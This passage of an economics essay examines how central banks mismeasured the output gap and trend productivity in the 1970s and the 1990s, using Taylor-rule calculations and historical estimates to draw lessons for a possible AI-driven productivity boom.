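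Barbarino, Berge and colleagues (2020), in *Which Output Gap Estimates Are Stable in Real Time and Why?*, agree with Edge and Rudd, but their evidence is weaker than it seems. They used the staff's estimates from late 2013 as final, which include the March 2012 revision, and found that the typical revision for 1998 to 2013 was only 0.49 times the typical gap. Their figures imply a typical revision of about 1.2 points, hardly less than the 1.3 points Quast and Wolters found for 1994 to 2006. The ratio is lower mainly because the 2007–09 recession made the gap much larger. In the three years before business-cycle peaks, the staff's real-time gap had the right sign only 63 percent of the time.

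The clearest improvement is in the average error. The staff put the gap about 2.2 points too low on average in the 1980s and early 1990s, but their average error in 1994–2006 was close to zero. Individual estimates are still typically off by a point or more, and forecasts are less accurate. Berge (2021), in *Time-varying uncertainty of the Federal Reserve’s output gap estimate*, found that the staff's figures typically changed over the following three years by about 1 point for the latest quarter and 2.4 points for forecasts two years ahead. In July 2008, for example, the staff projected a gap of −1.5 percent for the second quarter of 2009, but by 2011 they estimated that it had been −7.7 percent.

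Adding unemployment data seems to help. In Barbarino and colleagues' tests, an unobserved-components model with GDP alone estimated the sign of the output gap correctly in 65 percent of quarters, and adding unemployment raised this to 81 percent. The improvement came mostly from a better estimate at the end of the data. But a model that uses unemployment this way depends on Okun's law. If firms used AI to produce the same output with fewer people, unemployment would rise without any fall in demand, and the model might at first count all the newly unemployed as slack.

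### Why a change in trend takes years to recognise

Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, uses the term "recognition problem" to describe how it often takes years to distinguish a change in trend productivity growth from ordinary ups and downs. Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that US productivity growth over four quarters has ranged from −2 to 7 percent. The long periods of fast and slow growth differ by much less, with growth of about 3 percent a year in the fast periods and 1.5 percent in the slow ones.

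In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004), the standard deviation of annual productivity growth is about the same size as the shifts in trend. Suppose both are 1.5 points and the swings in different years are independent. The average of n years of growth then has a standard error of 1.5/√n points. Even an economist who knows when the shift began would need four years of data before a shift of 1.5 points is twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously.

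Edge and colleagues describe how forecasters learn with a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

Here λ is the Kalman gain, the share of each surprise that goes into the estimate of trend growth. Edge and colleagues used a gain of 0.115 a year, based on earlier research on GDP. This gain is right if a typical annual change in trend growth is about an eighth the size of a typical one-off swing.

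Applied to the data available at the time, the rule gave results close to the trend estimates that official and private forecasters published after the slowdown of the 1970s and the speed-up of the 1990s. A gain of about 0.10 fitted the later survey forecasts best. Williams reports that the rule has continued to track forecasters' estimates in the two decades since, so the fit was not just a product of the data used to develop the rule.

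To see what such a gain implies, suppose trend growth jumps from 1.5 to 3 percent a year and the estimate closes a tenth of the remaining distance each year. Ignoring other swings in growth, the estimate after n years is

3 − 1.5 × 0.9ⁿ

The estimate of trend growth reflects half the shift after about 6.6 years, when 0.9ⁿ equals 0.5. The last column of the table shows what happens to potential output if an authority starts from the correct level and extends it each year using only its latest estimate of trend growth.

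| Years after the jump | Estimated trend growth | Share of the shift recognised | Shortfall in estimated potential output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.65% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.91% | 27% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 2.11% | 41% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 2.48% | 65% | 9.1% |

The shortfall in estimated potential output keeps growing even as the growth estimate improves, because each year's error adds to the earlier ones, and it would eventually approach 14 percent. If actual output kept up with true potential, the authority would estimate an output gap of about +6 percent after five years, and following the Taylor rule would put interest rates about 3 points too high.

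In practice the error would probably be smaller. CBO and the Bank of Canada revise both the level and the growth rate of potential output when they get new data, and a central bank that saw inflation stay low would have reason to doubt a gap of 6 percent. The example is closer to the Council of Economic Advisers' old method of extending a trend line from 1955. But a lasting change in growth is harder to handle than a single jump in the level of output. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz point out that the usual filters eventually adjust to a one-time gain but lag behind a change in trend for years.

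With a higher gain of 0.22, forecasters would recognise half the shift in less than three years. But a single year in which productivity grew 5 percentage points faster than trend would raise their estimate of trend growth by 1.1 points, even if the true trend had not changed. Past data provide little help in choosing the gain, since the margins of error around estimates of it are very wide and in one case include zero.

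The rule puts the same share of every surprise into the trend, whatever the gain and whether or not the surprise lasts. Official estimates of potential output have a similar flaw. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2018), in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output*, found that real-time estimates for the United States and other countries respond gradually and similarly to temporary and permanent shocks. As Ramey (2018) put it in a discussion that shares the paper's title, leading institutions overreact to temporary shocks and underreact to permanent ones.

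AI could change trend growth by much more than it has changed in the past. If trend growth rose from 1.5 to 6 percent, the rule's estimate would still take 6.6 years to reflect half the increase, which is surely slower than economists would be. A rise of 4.5 points is three times the usual annual swing, and they would probably notice it within a year or two if the statistics captured the extra output. A smaller acceleration would be much easier to miss. The calculation that gave four years for a shift of 1.5 points gives nine years for a shift of one point.

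## What went wrong in the 1970s?

In the 1970s, US productivity growth slowed while official estimates of potential output kept growing at close to the old rate. The Council of Economic Advisers therefore reported far more slack than later estimates show, and the Federal Reserve kept interest rates low partly for that reason. Consumer price inflation was 3.3 percent in 1972, 11.0 percent in 1974 and 13.5 percent in 1980 (Nelson 2004, *The Great Inflation of the Seventies*). Economists disagree about how much these estimates of potential output contributed to the Great Inflation, as the episode is known.

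### How the estimates fell behind

The Council reported in *Economic Policy and Outlook* (1977) that output per hour in the US private sector grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1948 to 1966 and by 2.1 percent a year from 1966 to 1973. The slowdown was hard to see in total output at first because baby boomers were starting work and the labour force was growing faster. Productivity then fell much further in 1974 than in earlier recessions, and Clark noted that it was still low in 1976. Productivity normally recovers after a recession, so economists needed time to conclude that some of the loss might be permanent.

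Even in 1977 the Council could explain only part of the slowdown. It attributed almost a third to a slower movement of workers from farms into more productive jobs, between a tenth and a third to slower growth in capital per hour, and about a tenth to a younger and less experienced workforce. It warned that some of these effects overlapped.

The table shows the assumptions behind the Council's estimates of potential output.

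| Year of estimate | Growth of potential output | Unemployment rate at full employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1970 | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| 1974 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1976 | 3.75% | 4.0% |
| 1977 | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| 1979 | 3.0% | 5.1% |

The Council's assumption that potential output would grow by 4.3 percent a year looked reasonable in 1970. Output had grown by 4.2 percent a year over the previous two decades, and the economist George Perry arrived at 4.3 percent by a different method. But from 1970 to 1998 output grew by only 2.8 percent a year. If potential output grows by 3 percent a year and the Council assumes 4.3 percent, its estimate of potential output is more than 6 percent too high after five years.

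The unemployment assumption was also out of date. People under 25 made up 15 percent of the labour force in 1955 and 24 percent in 1976. They move in and out of work more often than older people, so an unemployment rate of 4 percent now meant a much tighter labour market. The CBO later estimated that the natural rate in the 1970s was about 6 percent. By Okun's law, setting the natural rate 2 points too low makes estimated potential output about 6 percent too high. Adding this to the error in the growth rate would count some of it twice, because a rising natural rate slows the growth of potential output.

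In 1973 the Council had signs that its estimate of potential output was too high. It estimated that output was 2.4 percent below potential that year, but firms were running short of workers and raw materials, and inflation was accelerating. The Council first cut its estimate of potential in January 1974. It made a much larger cut in January 1977, lowering the estimate for 1976 by 4 percentage points, but *Economic Review of 1976* (1977) still put the gap at the end of 1976 at 8 percent of potential.

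The Council's estimates of the output gap for the second quarter of 1975, at the bottom of the recession, improved slowly. The Council first put the gap at about −15 percent, then at −10 percent in 1977 and about −8 percent in 1979. By 2009, CBO's estimate for the same quarter was −5.0 percent.

Part of the error came from the statistics on actual output. Orphanides (2002), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, calculates that early data made the recessions of 1970 and 1974 look worse than they were, and that this could account for as much as 5 points of the error in the 1975 gap. That is much more than the typical effect of data revisions in Orphanides and van Norden's tests.

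### The Taylor rule with the data of the time

Calculated with later data, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate well above the actual federal funds rate for most of the 1970s, so the decade looks like a simple failure to follow the rule. Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, tested whether the rule would have helped policymakers at the time. For each quarter from late 1968 to the end of 1979, he applied the rule to the inflation and output figures the Commerce Department had just published and the Council of Economic Advisers' latest estimate of potential output.

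Real-time estimates of the output gap were too negative by about 2 percentage points in 1969 and more than 10 in 1975. The Taylor rule gives the gap a weight of one half, so these errors lowered the recommended interest rate by about 1 point in 1969 and more than 5 in 1975. Early figures also understated inflation by over a point in the two years before 1974, which lowered the recommended rate by another 1.5 points or more. With real-time data, the rule gives roughly the interest rates that the Federal Reserve set.

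The third quarter of 1975, when the figures for the second quarter were the latest available, shows the size of the effect. Taylor's formula simplifies to

interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The Council's gap was −16.2 in the logarithmic units that Orphanides used, which is the same as −15 percent. With inflation of 9.1 percent, the rule gives

1 + 1.5 × 9.1 + 0.5 × (−16.2) = 6.6 percent

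With CBO's later gap of −5.0 percent, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 12.2 percent. The federal funds rate averaged 5.8 percent in 1975. The rule's two rates are rough, because they use consumer price inflation for the whole year, 9.1 percent, while Orphanides used a broader price index. But the 5.6-point difference between them comes entirely from the different gap estimates.

Federal Reserve meeting records suggest that officials did use such numbers. In August 1970 the rate-setting committee was split six to six over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued for easing because the staff's forecast implied a gap of 5.5 to 6 percent by the following spring, which he thought unsatisfactory. The committee eased. In May 1975 the staff advised that there was so much slack that growth could far exceed their forecast for a long time before excess demand became a problem again.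 The committee did not act on this advice, and inflation still turned out worse than the staff expected.

The rule fits actual policy less well in 1976, when the federal funds rate was consistently about 2 points above the rate the rule prescribed using real-time data. Orphanides points out that the rule would have matched the actual rate if the gap had been 4 points smaller, which was the size of the Council's revision in January 1977. Officials may have expected the revision. But if they did, they had stopped believing the published figures, so those figures are a poor guide to their thinking that year.

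Orphanides also derives how much inflation a lasting error would cause. Inflation can settle at a constant rate only if the real interest rate equals the neutral rate, which is 2 percent in Taylor's rule. The nominal rate is then p + 2, where p is inflation. Putting this into the rule leaves

0.5(p − 2) + 0.5y = 0, so p = 2 − y

Here y is the central bank's estimate of the output gap, while the true gap is zero. If the bank estimates a gap of −6 percent, inflation settles at 8 percent instead of 2 percent, because at that level the rate increase for high inflation exactly cancels the rate cut for slack that doesn't exist. Underestimating potential output has the opposite effect. If AI raised potential output and the official estimate was 3 percent too low for years, the same formula would give inflation of −1 percent.

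### The same mistake in Britain

British inflation was higher than American inflation for most of the decade and reached 24.7 percent in 1975. The Treasury, which controlled interest rates until 1997, did not publish an output gap, so *UK inflation in the 1970s and 1980s* (Nelson and Nikolov, 2001) reconstructed one from budget speeches, official statements and old issues of the national statistics.

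Ministers and officials thought potential output was growing by 3 percent a year. They raised their estimate to 3.5 percent in 1972, shortly before growth slowed, and returned it to 3 percent in 1974. They did not accept until mid-1979 that potential growth had been much lower since late 1973, and they then put it at 1 percent. The budget of April 1976 planned for output to grow by 5.5 percent a year to use up spare capacity, which the government believed was about 7.5 percent of potential output. Nelson and Nikolov later estimated spare capacity at 0.7 percent.

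Real-time estimates of Britain's output gap in the 1970s were too low by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Overestimates of potential output accounted for 3.0 points of this error, and early GDP figures that were later revised up accounted for the other 4.1. British officials would have greatly overestimated slack even if they had estimated potential output correctly.

Nelson and Nikolov estimated the effect on inflation by putting these errors into a small model of the economy in which the central bank follows a Taylor rule. In the model, the errors raised average inflation by 3.0 to 7.1 percentage points, compared with actual inflation of 12.6 percent a year. The lower figure assumes that officials foresaw every revision to GDP and were wrong only about potential output. Both figures are the same size as the errors because, as in Orphanides's formula, each point of error in the gap adds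 one point to inflation. The figures also depend on how strongly officials reacted to the gap. If they moved the interest rate by 0.3 points for each point of gap instead of 0.5, the upper figure would fall from 7.1 to about 4.3.

Orphanides's main result does not hold for Britain. Even with officials' mistaken estimate of the output gap, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of more than 35 percent in 1975, and the actual rate never went above 11 percent. Inflation would probably not have reached 25 percent if the Treasury had followed the rule in earlier years, so nobody would have had to set a rate of 35 percent. But British policy was clearly too loose even for an economy with as much slack as officials thought it had.

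### Were better estimates available?

Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009), in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, agree that economists should judge the Federal Reserve by the data it had, but think Orphanides chose the wrong data. They calculated other output gaps that an economist could have estimated at the time. The table shows these gaps for the two quarters after unemployment peaked, and the last column shows the interest rate the Taylor rule gives for the 1975 gaps with inflation of 9.1 percent.

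| Estimate | Gap, first quarter of 1972 | Gap, third quarter of 1975 | Interest rate under the rule, 1975 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Economic Advisers | −6.7 | −16.2 | 6.6% |
| Straight-line trend | −2.2 | −10.8 | 9.3% |
| Curved trend | −2.9 | −10.4 | 9.5% |
| Okun's law | −2.4 | −10.2 | 9.6% |
| HP filter | 0.0 | −5.9 | 11.7% |
| CBO, as of 2009 | −1.3 | −5.0 | 12.2% |

The real-time estimates use data for the previous quarter, and the CBO figures are for the same quarter. With any of these gaps except the Council's, the rule gives an interest rate at least 3.5 percentage points above the actual average for 1975. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell conclude that policy was too loose even by the standards of the time.

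They give little weight to the HP filter, which economists could not use until the early 1980s, and prefer the gap from Okun's law. Unemployment peaked at 8.9 percent in 1975. By then, several economists had published estimates of the natural rate close to 5.5 percent. Multiplying the 3.4-point difference by three gives a gap of −10.2 percent. The Council itself seems to have doubted its official rate. When it raised the rate to 4.9 percent in 1977, it added that the true figure might be closer to 5.5 percent.

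Taylor went further, arguing that the Council's estimates had become politicised and that serious analysts such as Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, ignored them. This is less convincing because, as Nelson points out, a government has little to gain from exaggerating how far output has fallen short of potential, and Jimmy Carter attacked President Ford over the size of the gap in a 1976 election debate. Private forecasters also produced similar estimates. Otto Eckstein of Data Resources, for example, wrote in 1976 that output had fallen 14.5 percent below its full-employment path.

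The Council's figures are probably a fair guide to what officials believed in 1970, when a governor quoted a very similar gap in a meeting and most research supported the Council. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell have the stronger argument for 1975, because research on unemployment had shifted away from the Council's view by then. But their preferred gap for that year is twice CBO's later estimate. Economists had noticed the change in the labour force but missed much of the change in productivity. Using the best research of the time would have reduced the error from about 11 points to about 5.

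### Other explanations for the inflation

Many economists think the Federal Reserve responded too weakly to inflation. If a central bank raises its interest rate by less than a point for each extra point of inflation, the real rate falls as inflation rises, which makes inflation worse. Using revised data, Nelson estimated that the US response was between 0.5 and 0.7 points from 1966 to 1979. After 1980, the response was well above 1 point.

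Orphanides, in *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, found that interest rates responded by 1.5 points to each point of inflation when he used the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff made at the time. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, using the straight-line gap, likewise found a stronger response to forecast inflation (1.3 points) than to actual inflation (0.95 points). The forecasts were about a point too low on average, and they argue that responding firmly to forecasts that are always too optimistic does not count as controlling inflation. That seems right as a judgment of the policy, but the output gap still helps explain the forecast errors, since forecasters who believe the economy has a lot of slack will expect inflation to fall. The evidence of a weak response is much stronger for Britain, where the response was only about 0.3 points even with real-time data.

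Another explanation is that officials accepted higher inflation because they believed it would permanently lower unemployment. Nelson rejects this for both countries. A central bank with a high inflation target would still raise interest rates firmly when inflation exceeded the target, and he finds no such response before 1979. The results with forecasts weaken this argument for the United States, but the officials' own views also count against the theory. Burns had accepted by the end of the 1960s that there was no lasting trade-off, and so had Herbert Stein, who later chaired the Council under President Nixon. Stein thought unemployment slightly above 4 percent would be enough to hold down inflation. He later called the belief in a natural rate of 4 percent "the most serious error of the Nixon CEA".

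Nelson's own explanation is that officials did not think monetary policy could control inflation. They blamed inflation on factors such as union wage demands and oil prices, and relied on wage and price controls to reduce it. In 1971 both governments combined controls with low interest rates, which they hoped would raise output and employment. By 1974 John Dunlop, who ran the US agency in charge of the controls, was saying "we just don't know how to control inflation". Nelson and Nikolov found that in Britain this neglect of monetary policy played a major role alongside the inaccurate estimates of demand. Oil prices added to inflation, but British inflation had reached 9.5 percent in 1971, two years before the first oil shock.

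This explanation fits well with the mistaken gap estimates. The economist Lars Svensson argued against Orphanides that high inflation should have made officials doubt that there was so much slack. But high inflation would not have raised that doubt if officials thought inflation had nothing to do with slack. Nelson therefore treats the mismeasured gap as an additional cause that explains a sizeable part of the inflation but not most of the policy mistake.

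### How much inflation did the error cause?

Nelson and Nikolov's range of 3.0 to 7.1 percentage points is a quarter to just over half of Britain's average inflation in the 1970s.

Orphanides's formula gives a rough estimate of how much excess inflation in the United States errors in the output gap could explain. Consumer price inflation averaged 7.1 percent from 1970 to 1979, 5.1 points above the 2 percent target in Taylor's rule. Compared with CBO's later estimates, the Council's gap was 5.4 points too low at the end of 1971 and 11.2 points too low in mid-1975. Lasting errors of that size would explain more than all of the excess inflation. The gap from Okun's law was too low by 1.1 and 5.2 points on the same dates. A lasting error equal to their average, about 3 points, would explain roughly 60 percent of the excess. The share may well be smaller, because the average uses only two quarters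 and 1975 was an unusually bad year.

The effect of the mistaken gap is also hard to separate from the effect of a weak response to inflation, because each makes the other worse. Under Taylor's rule, which raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, a gap estimate that is 3 points too low adds 3 points to inflation. If the rate rises by only 1.25 points for each point of inflation, the same error adds 6 points. If it rises by 1 point or less, inflation keeps rising for as long as the error lasts.

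## What happened in the productivity boom of the 1990s?

In the second half of the 1990s, official estimates of potential output were too low, the opposite of the error made in the 1970s. According to CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2001), US output grew by 4.4 percent a year from mid-1995 to mid-2000, compared with 2.8 percent a year from 1974 to 1995. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in 2000, around its lowest in 30 years. By the standard estimates, inflation should have risen well before unemployment fell that far. But the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) reports that core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices, kept falling through 1996 and 1997.

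The Congressional Budget Office estimated that output per hour had a trend growth rate of 1.5 percent a year before 1995 and actually grew 2.9 percent a year afterwards. Computer makers were improving their products faster than before, so computing power became much cheaper and other firms bought far more of it. The boom lasted about eight years, and Klein (2026) calculates in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that it left output per hour 14 percent above its earlier trend.

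### What forecasters believed at the time

The first productivity figures wrongly suggested in late 1996 that productivity had almost stopped growing. They showed four-quarter growth in output per hour slowing from 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later. The revised data show it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 percent over the same period.

The table shows how slowly forecasters changed their ten-year projections of GDP growth. Blue Chip is a survey of private forecasters.

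| Year of projection | CBO | Blue Chip | Clinton administration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1998 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1999 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 2000 | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 2001 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% |

At first, forecasters mostly treated the boom as temporary. In July 1999, CBO (1999) raised its growth forecasts for that year and the next but still projected only 2.4 percent a year for 2001 to 2009. The St. Louis Fed's *CBO's Growth Outlook* (2000) shows that by November 2000, about five years into the boom, CBO had raised its estimate of potential growth for 1994 to 2000. About 0.3 points of the increase in the estimate between 1999 and 2000 came from a statistical change, as GDP began to include business spending on software.

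Federal Reserve staff were also slow at first. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) traces the staff's estimates through the transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates.

| FOMC meeting | Staff estimate of trend productivity growth |
| --- | --- |
| August 1992 | 1.0% |
| May 1998 | 1.5% |
| March 1999 | 1.9% |
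| June 1999 | 2.25% |
| February 2000 | 3.0% |
| August 2000 | 3.5%, rising to 3.75% in 2001 |

The staff doubled their estimate in less than two years, and by June 1999 it was higher than most other forecasters' estimates. The Council of Economic Advisers still estimated 1.6 percent, and private forecasters estimated about 1.5 percent until 2000, when they raised their figure to around 2.5 percent. The Federal Reserve did not disclose the staff's revision, so outsiders could not learn from it. In June 1999 its chairman, Alan Greenspan, argued against raising the targets for money growth, partly because explaining the increase would have revealed the new estimate.

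Estimates of the natural rate of unemployment were also too high. In July 1996 the staff put it between 5.5 and 6 percent. By December 1997 unemployment was 4.7 percent, which by Okun's three-to-one ratio implied an output gap of between +2.4 and +3.9 percent. Money and Banking's *Forecasting Trend Growth* reports a similar figure from CBO, whose estimates around 1998 showed output more than 3 percent above potential. By 2015 the estimated gap for that same period was close to zero, because statisticians had raised actual GDP by nearly 3 percent and CBO had raised potential GDP by almost 6 percent.

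CBO based its revisions partly on inflation. In 2001 it attributed most of the rise in potential growth to investment, especially in computers, and some to faster TFP growth. It also added about 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth for 1996 to 2000 to make its estimate "more compatible with the observed weakness of inflation". By then it thought unemployment of close to 5 percent was compatible with stable inflation. It warned that unemployment of 4 percent was probably too low to last, because wages can take several years to catch up with a sudden rise in productivity growth, and inflation stays low in the meantime.

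### How Greenspan inferred a productivity boom

Greenspan thought productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed. His reasoning amounts to some simple arithmetic. Leaving out imported materials and other costs,

price growth ≈ wage growth − productivity growth + growth in profit margins

In July 1996, Greenspan (1996) told Congress that wage growth had picked up, though by less than past experience would have predicted. Broad measures of inflation were edging down, and profit margins were holding up much later in the expansion than usual. If wages rise faster and prices do not, either profit margins are shrinking or productivity is growing faster, so the strength of margins suggested faster productivity growth. In September he told the FOMC that the behaviour of prices made sense only if "productivity is indeed rising a lot faster than our statistics indicate", according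 to *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s* (Wolman, 2026).

Later figures fit this account well. In 1998 companies outside the financial sector paid 4 percent more per hour of work, but their output per hour rose by 3.8 percent, so labour costs per unit of output rose by only 0.2 percent. If output per hour had risen by 1.5 percent, the staff's estimate of the trend that May, labour costs per unit would have risen by about 2.5 percent.

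Greenspan also looked for errors in the statistics. In 1996 he asked two staff economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to study productivity sector by sector. They found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses, a group that includes many law and medical practices, had fallen by about half a percent a year for two decades. Few people found this plausible. The sales figures were probably about right, so the price indexes probably overstated inflation, which made real output and productivity look lower than they were.

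Greenspan later described this study as his main research evidence against raising rates, but it supports his argument less directly than it seems to. If the statistics had understated productivity growth by the same amount for twenty years, correcting them would raise growth as much before 1995 as after it, and would not reveal an acceleration. The study did show that the aggregate figures could not rule out an acceleration. It also gave Greenspan a reason to rely on data for corporations, where productivity growth was stronger.

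Greenspan's timing was less impressive than his reputation suggests. He first raised the idea of a higher productivity trend in December 1992, when he argued that better software was finally letting firms make use of their computers. David Stockton of the Federal Reserve staff had warned that August that productivity usually jumps early in a recovery. A similar jump in the early 1980s had wrongly persuaded many people that the trend was 2 percent or more. Business productivity then fell for two quarters in 1993, and economists now date the acceleration to about 1995, so the FOMC would have been about three years early if it had acted on Greenspan's first version of the theory.

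Greenspan's second explanation for low inflation was that workers were afraid of losing their jobs to automation and so did not press for large pay rises. This would lower the natural rate of unemployment without any change in productivity growth. A lower natural rate raises the level of potential output once, while faster productivity growth raises it by more every year. Both explanations could have been true in 1996, and low inflation alone could not show how much each contributed. By early 1999 Greenspan thought the fear had, if anything, eased, yet inflation was still low, which made the productivity explanation more convincing.

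### Why faster productivity growth can call for higher interest rates

Al Broaddus, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, accepted that faster productivity growth could lower inflation for a while, but thought it also raised the neutral interest rate. He told the FOMC in May 1997 that when firms and workers expect faster productivity growth, firms expect higher profits and workers expect higher wages. They want to borrow and spend some of that income now, before the economy can produce the extra goods and services, and it takes higher real interest rates to persuade them to wait.

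A standard version of this relation is

r* = ρ + σg

Here g is trend growth in consumption per person, ρ measures how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, and σ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. If σ is 1 and consumption grows in line with productivity, one extra percentage point of trend productivity growth raises the neutral rate by one percentage point. Wolman quotes a 1997 article by the economists Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King that gives the same relation, and adds that interest rates would have to rise even if the economy were already at potential.

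Greenspan's argument changes the output gap in the Taylor rule, and Broaddus's changes the neutral rate. The table applies the rule to the late 1990s with inflation at 2.5 percent, roughly the core rate at the time. The higher neutral rate adds 1.1 points, which is how much CBO thought trend productivity growth in nonfarm business had risen.

| Output gap | Neutral real rate | Interest rate under the rule |
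| --- | --- | --- |
| +3% (estimate at the time) | 2.0% | 6.25% |
| +3% (estimate at the time) | 3.1% | 7.35% |
| 0 (later estimate) | 2.0% | 4.75% |
| 0 (later estimate) | 3.1% | 5.85% |

The two corrections nearly cancel out. Recognising that there was no positive gap lowers the interest rate by 1.5 points, and recognising a higher neutral rate raises it by 1.1 points. The actual federal funds rate was 5.5 percent from March 1997 until the autumn of 1998, close to the rate in the last row. The match is partly a coincidence, because the result depends on the value of σ and other things also affected the neutral rate.

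Broaddus's theory held up better than his forecasts. He predicted higher inflation in 1997 and dissented in November and December in favour of higher rates, but by May 1998 he had to admit that inflation had not risen as he expected. The speed at which households and firms recognised faster productivity growth may explain why. In simulations that Williams presented, if they recognise it immediately, they push up real interest rates at once, and inflation falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If they recognise it gradually, real rates rise later and inflation stays low for longer. Professional forecasters did not raise their estimates until 2000, so Broaddus's argument was probably weaker in 1997 than it became later.

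Investors seem to have recognized the faster productivity growth before forecasters did. In June 1998 Greenspan noted that stock analysts expected profits to grow by 13 or 14 percent a year over five years. Higher expected profits had raised share prices, and richer households were spending more. He came to see this as a danger, because spending could grow faster than supply even in a more productive economy.

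Laurence Meyer, a Federal Reserve governor, was more sceptical at first but came to a similar view. In May 1999 he called the staff's 2.25 percent estimate of trend productivity growth too aggressive. Within a year he was defending an estimate of 3 percent and using it to argue for higher interest rates, because demand was still growing faster than supply. In June 1999 Broaddus credited him with pointing out that real rates may need to rise even when the output gap is zero and inflation is on target. The Taylor rule does not allow for this because its neutral rate is fixed.

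### What the Federal Reserve did with interest rates

The FOMC raised the federal funds rate from 3 percent in early 1994 to 6 percent in early 1995, then lowered it to 5.25 percent by early 1996. In the second half of 1996, a substantial minority of members wanted to raise it again, but Greenspan persuaded the committee to wait. The committee raised the rate to 5.5 percent in March 1997. Because inflation kept falling, the real rate rose to around 3 percent that year without much further action.

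The FOMC next changed the federal funds rate in the autumn of 1998, when it cut the rate to 4.75 percent to protect the financial system after Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Between June 1999 and May 2000 it raised the rate to 6.5 percent.

Musalem (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses this record in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* to argue that productivity was not why the Federal Reserve eased policy. Musalem notes that the Fed kept its policy rate above 5 percent while core inflation fell from about 3 percent toward 2 percent, and cut it only for financial reasons. This correction is useful now that, as Gulf Times reported, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has held up Greenspan as a model for the next Fed chair.

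Although the committee left interest rates alone rather than cutting them, Greenspan's inference still mattered because it seems to have prevented an increase. With the output gap as economists estimated it at the time, the Taylor rule gives 6.25 percent, about three-quarters of a point more than the rate the committee set.

The evidence is less clear on whether the committee waited too long. Consumer price inflation rose from 1–2 percent in 1997 and 1998 to 3–4 percent from early 2000 to mid-2001. Energy prices contributed to the rise, and in May 2000 the staff expected core inflation to be only about 2 percent in 2001. The committee could also have raised rates too far. In June 2000 one board member, Edward Gramlich, suggested that it might already have raised them enough, and the economy was in recession the following year.

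### How much of the low inflation was luck?

Inflation was also low for other reasons. Recessions in Asia reduced demand for oil, metals and grain, and the dollar rose as investors moved money to the United States. CBO reports that import prices, excluding oil and computers, fell by 2.3 percent a year between 1996 and 1999, after rising by 3.0 percent a year over the previous decade. If these imports made up a tenth of what consumers bought, the change would have directly lowered annual inflation by about half a percentage point. Foreign competition also made it harder for American firms to raise their prices.

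Cheap imported materials weaken Greenspan's inference, because they would also let firms pay higher wages without raising prices or losing profits. They also make CBO's adjustment to TFP look doubtful, since some of the low inflation CBO was trying to match had nothing to do with American productivity. In October 1999 Meyer counted nine factors likely to push inflation up, and several were reversals of earlier good luck, such as a rebound in import prices.

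The federal budget also helped, moving from a deficit of $164 billion in 1995 to a surplus of $236 billion in 2000. As the government borrowed less, more saving was available for private investment, which would have lowered the neutral interest rate while faster productivity growth was raising it. CBO attributed most of the budget's improvement to economic developments that increased tax revenue, so the boom itself produced much of the surplus.

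Luck explains only part of the episode. Falling import prices can hold down inflation, but they do not explain the 14 percent rise in American workers' output per hour, and the revised statistics confirmed the productivity gain without inferring it from inflation. Luck did give the FOMC more time. If import prices had kept rising as they had over the previous decade, inflation would probably have been higher, and Greenspan would have found it much harder to persuade his colleagues to wait for better data. Musalem notes that the favourable forces of the 1990s are now absent or have reversed, so a central bank would have less time to recognise an AI boom.

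### Why forecasters missed the slowdown that followed

The boom ended only a few years after forecasters accepted it. The recession of 2001 made them more confident, because productivity growth rose during it instead of falling as it had in earlier recessions. In January 2001 CBO projected that potential output would grow by 3.3 percent a year through 2011, which supported its forecast of very large budget surpluses. CBO expected capital services to grow by 5.8 percent a year from 2001 to 2005, faster than the 5.0 percent of the boom years.

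Productivity growth fell back to about its old rate in the mid-2000s, and Williams reports that forecasters again took several years to recognise the change fully. Under the learning rule from Edge and colleagues, forecasters take 6.6 years to recognise half of a change in trend. The boom lasted about eight years, so their estimates of trend growth could still have been rising when the trend turned down.

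By the end of 2005, the error in estimates of the output gap had changed sign. Real-time estimates put output at least 1.5 percent below potential, but by 2015 economists thought output in late 2005 had been roughly equal to potential, almost entirely because CBO had lowered its estimates of potential output. Under the Taylor rule, the early estimate would have made interest rates about three-quarters of a percentage point too low.

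CBO's later downward revisions to potential output were larger than its upward revisions in the 1990s. CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP* reports that CBO once expected potential output to grow by 58 percent between 2000 and 2015, or about 3.1 percent a year. By 2015 it had cut that estimate to 38.5 percent, or 2.2 percent a year. Some of the cut probably reflects the recession of 2007–09, but Money and Banking found that the revisions had been consistently downward since the early 2000s.

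## How much AI is in today's official estimates?

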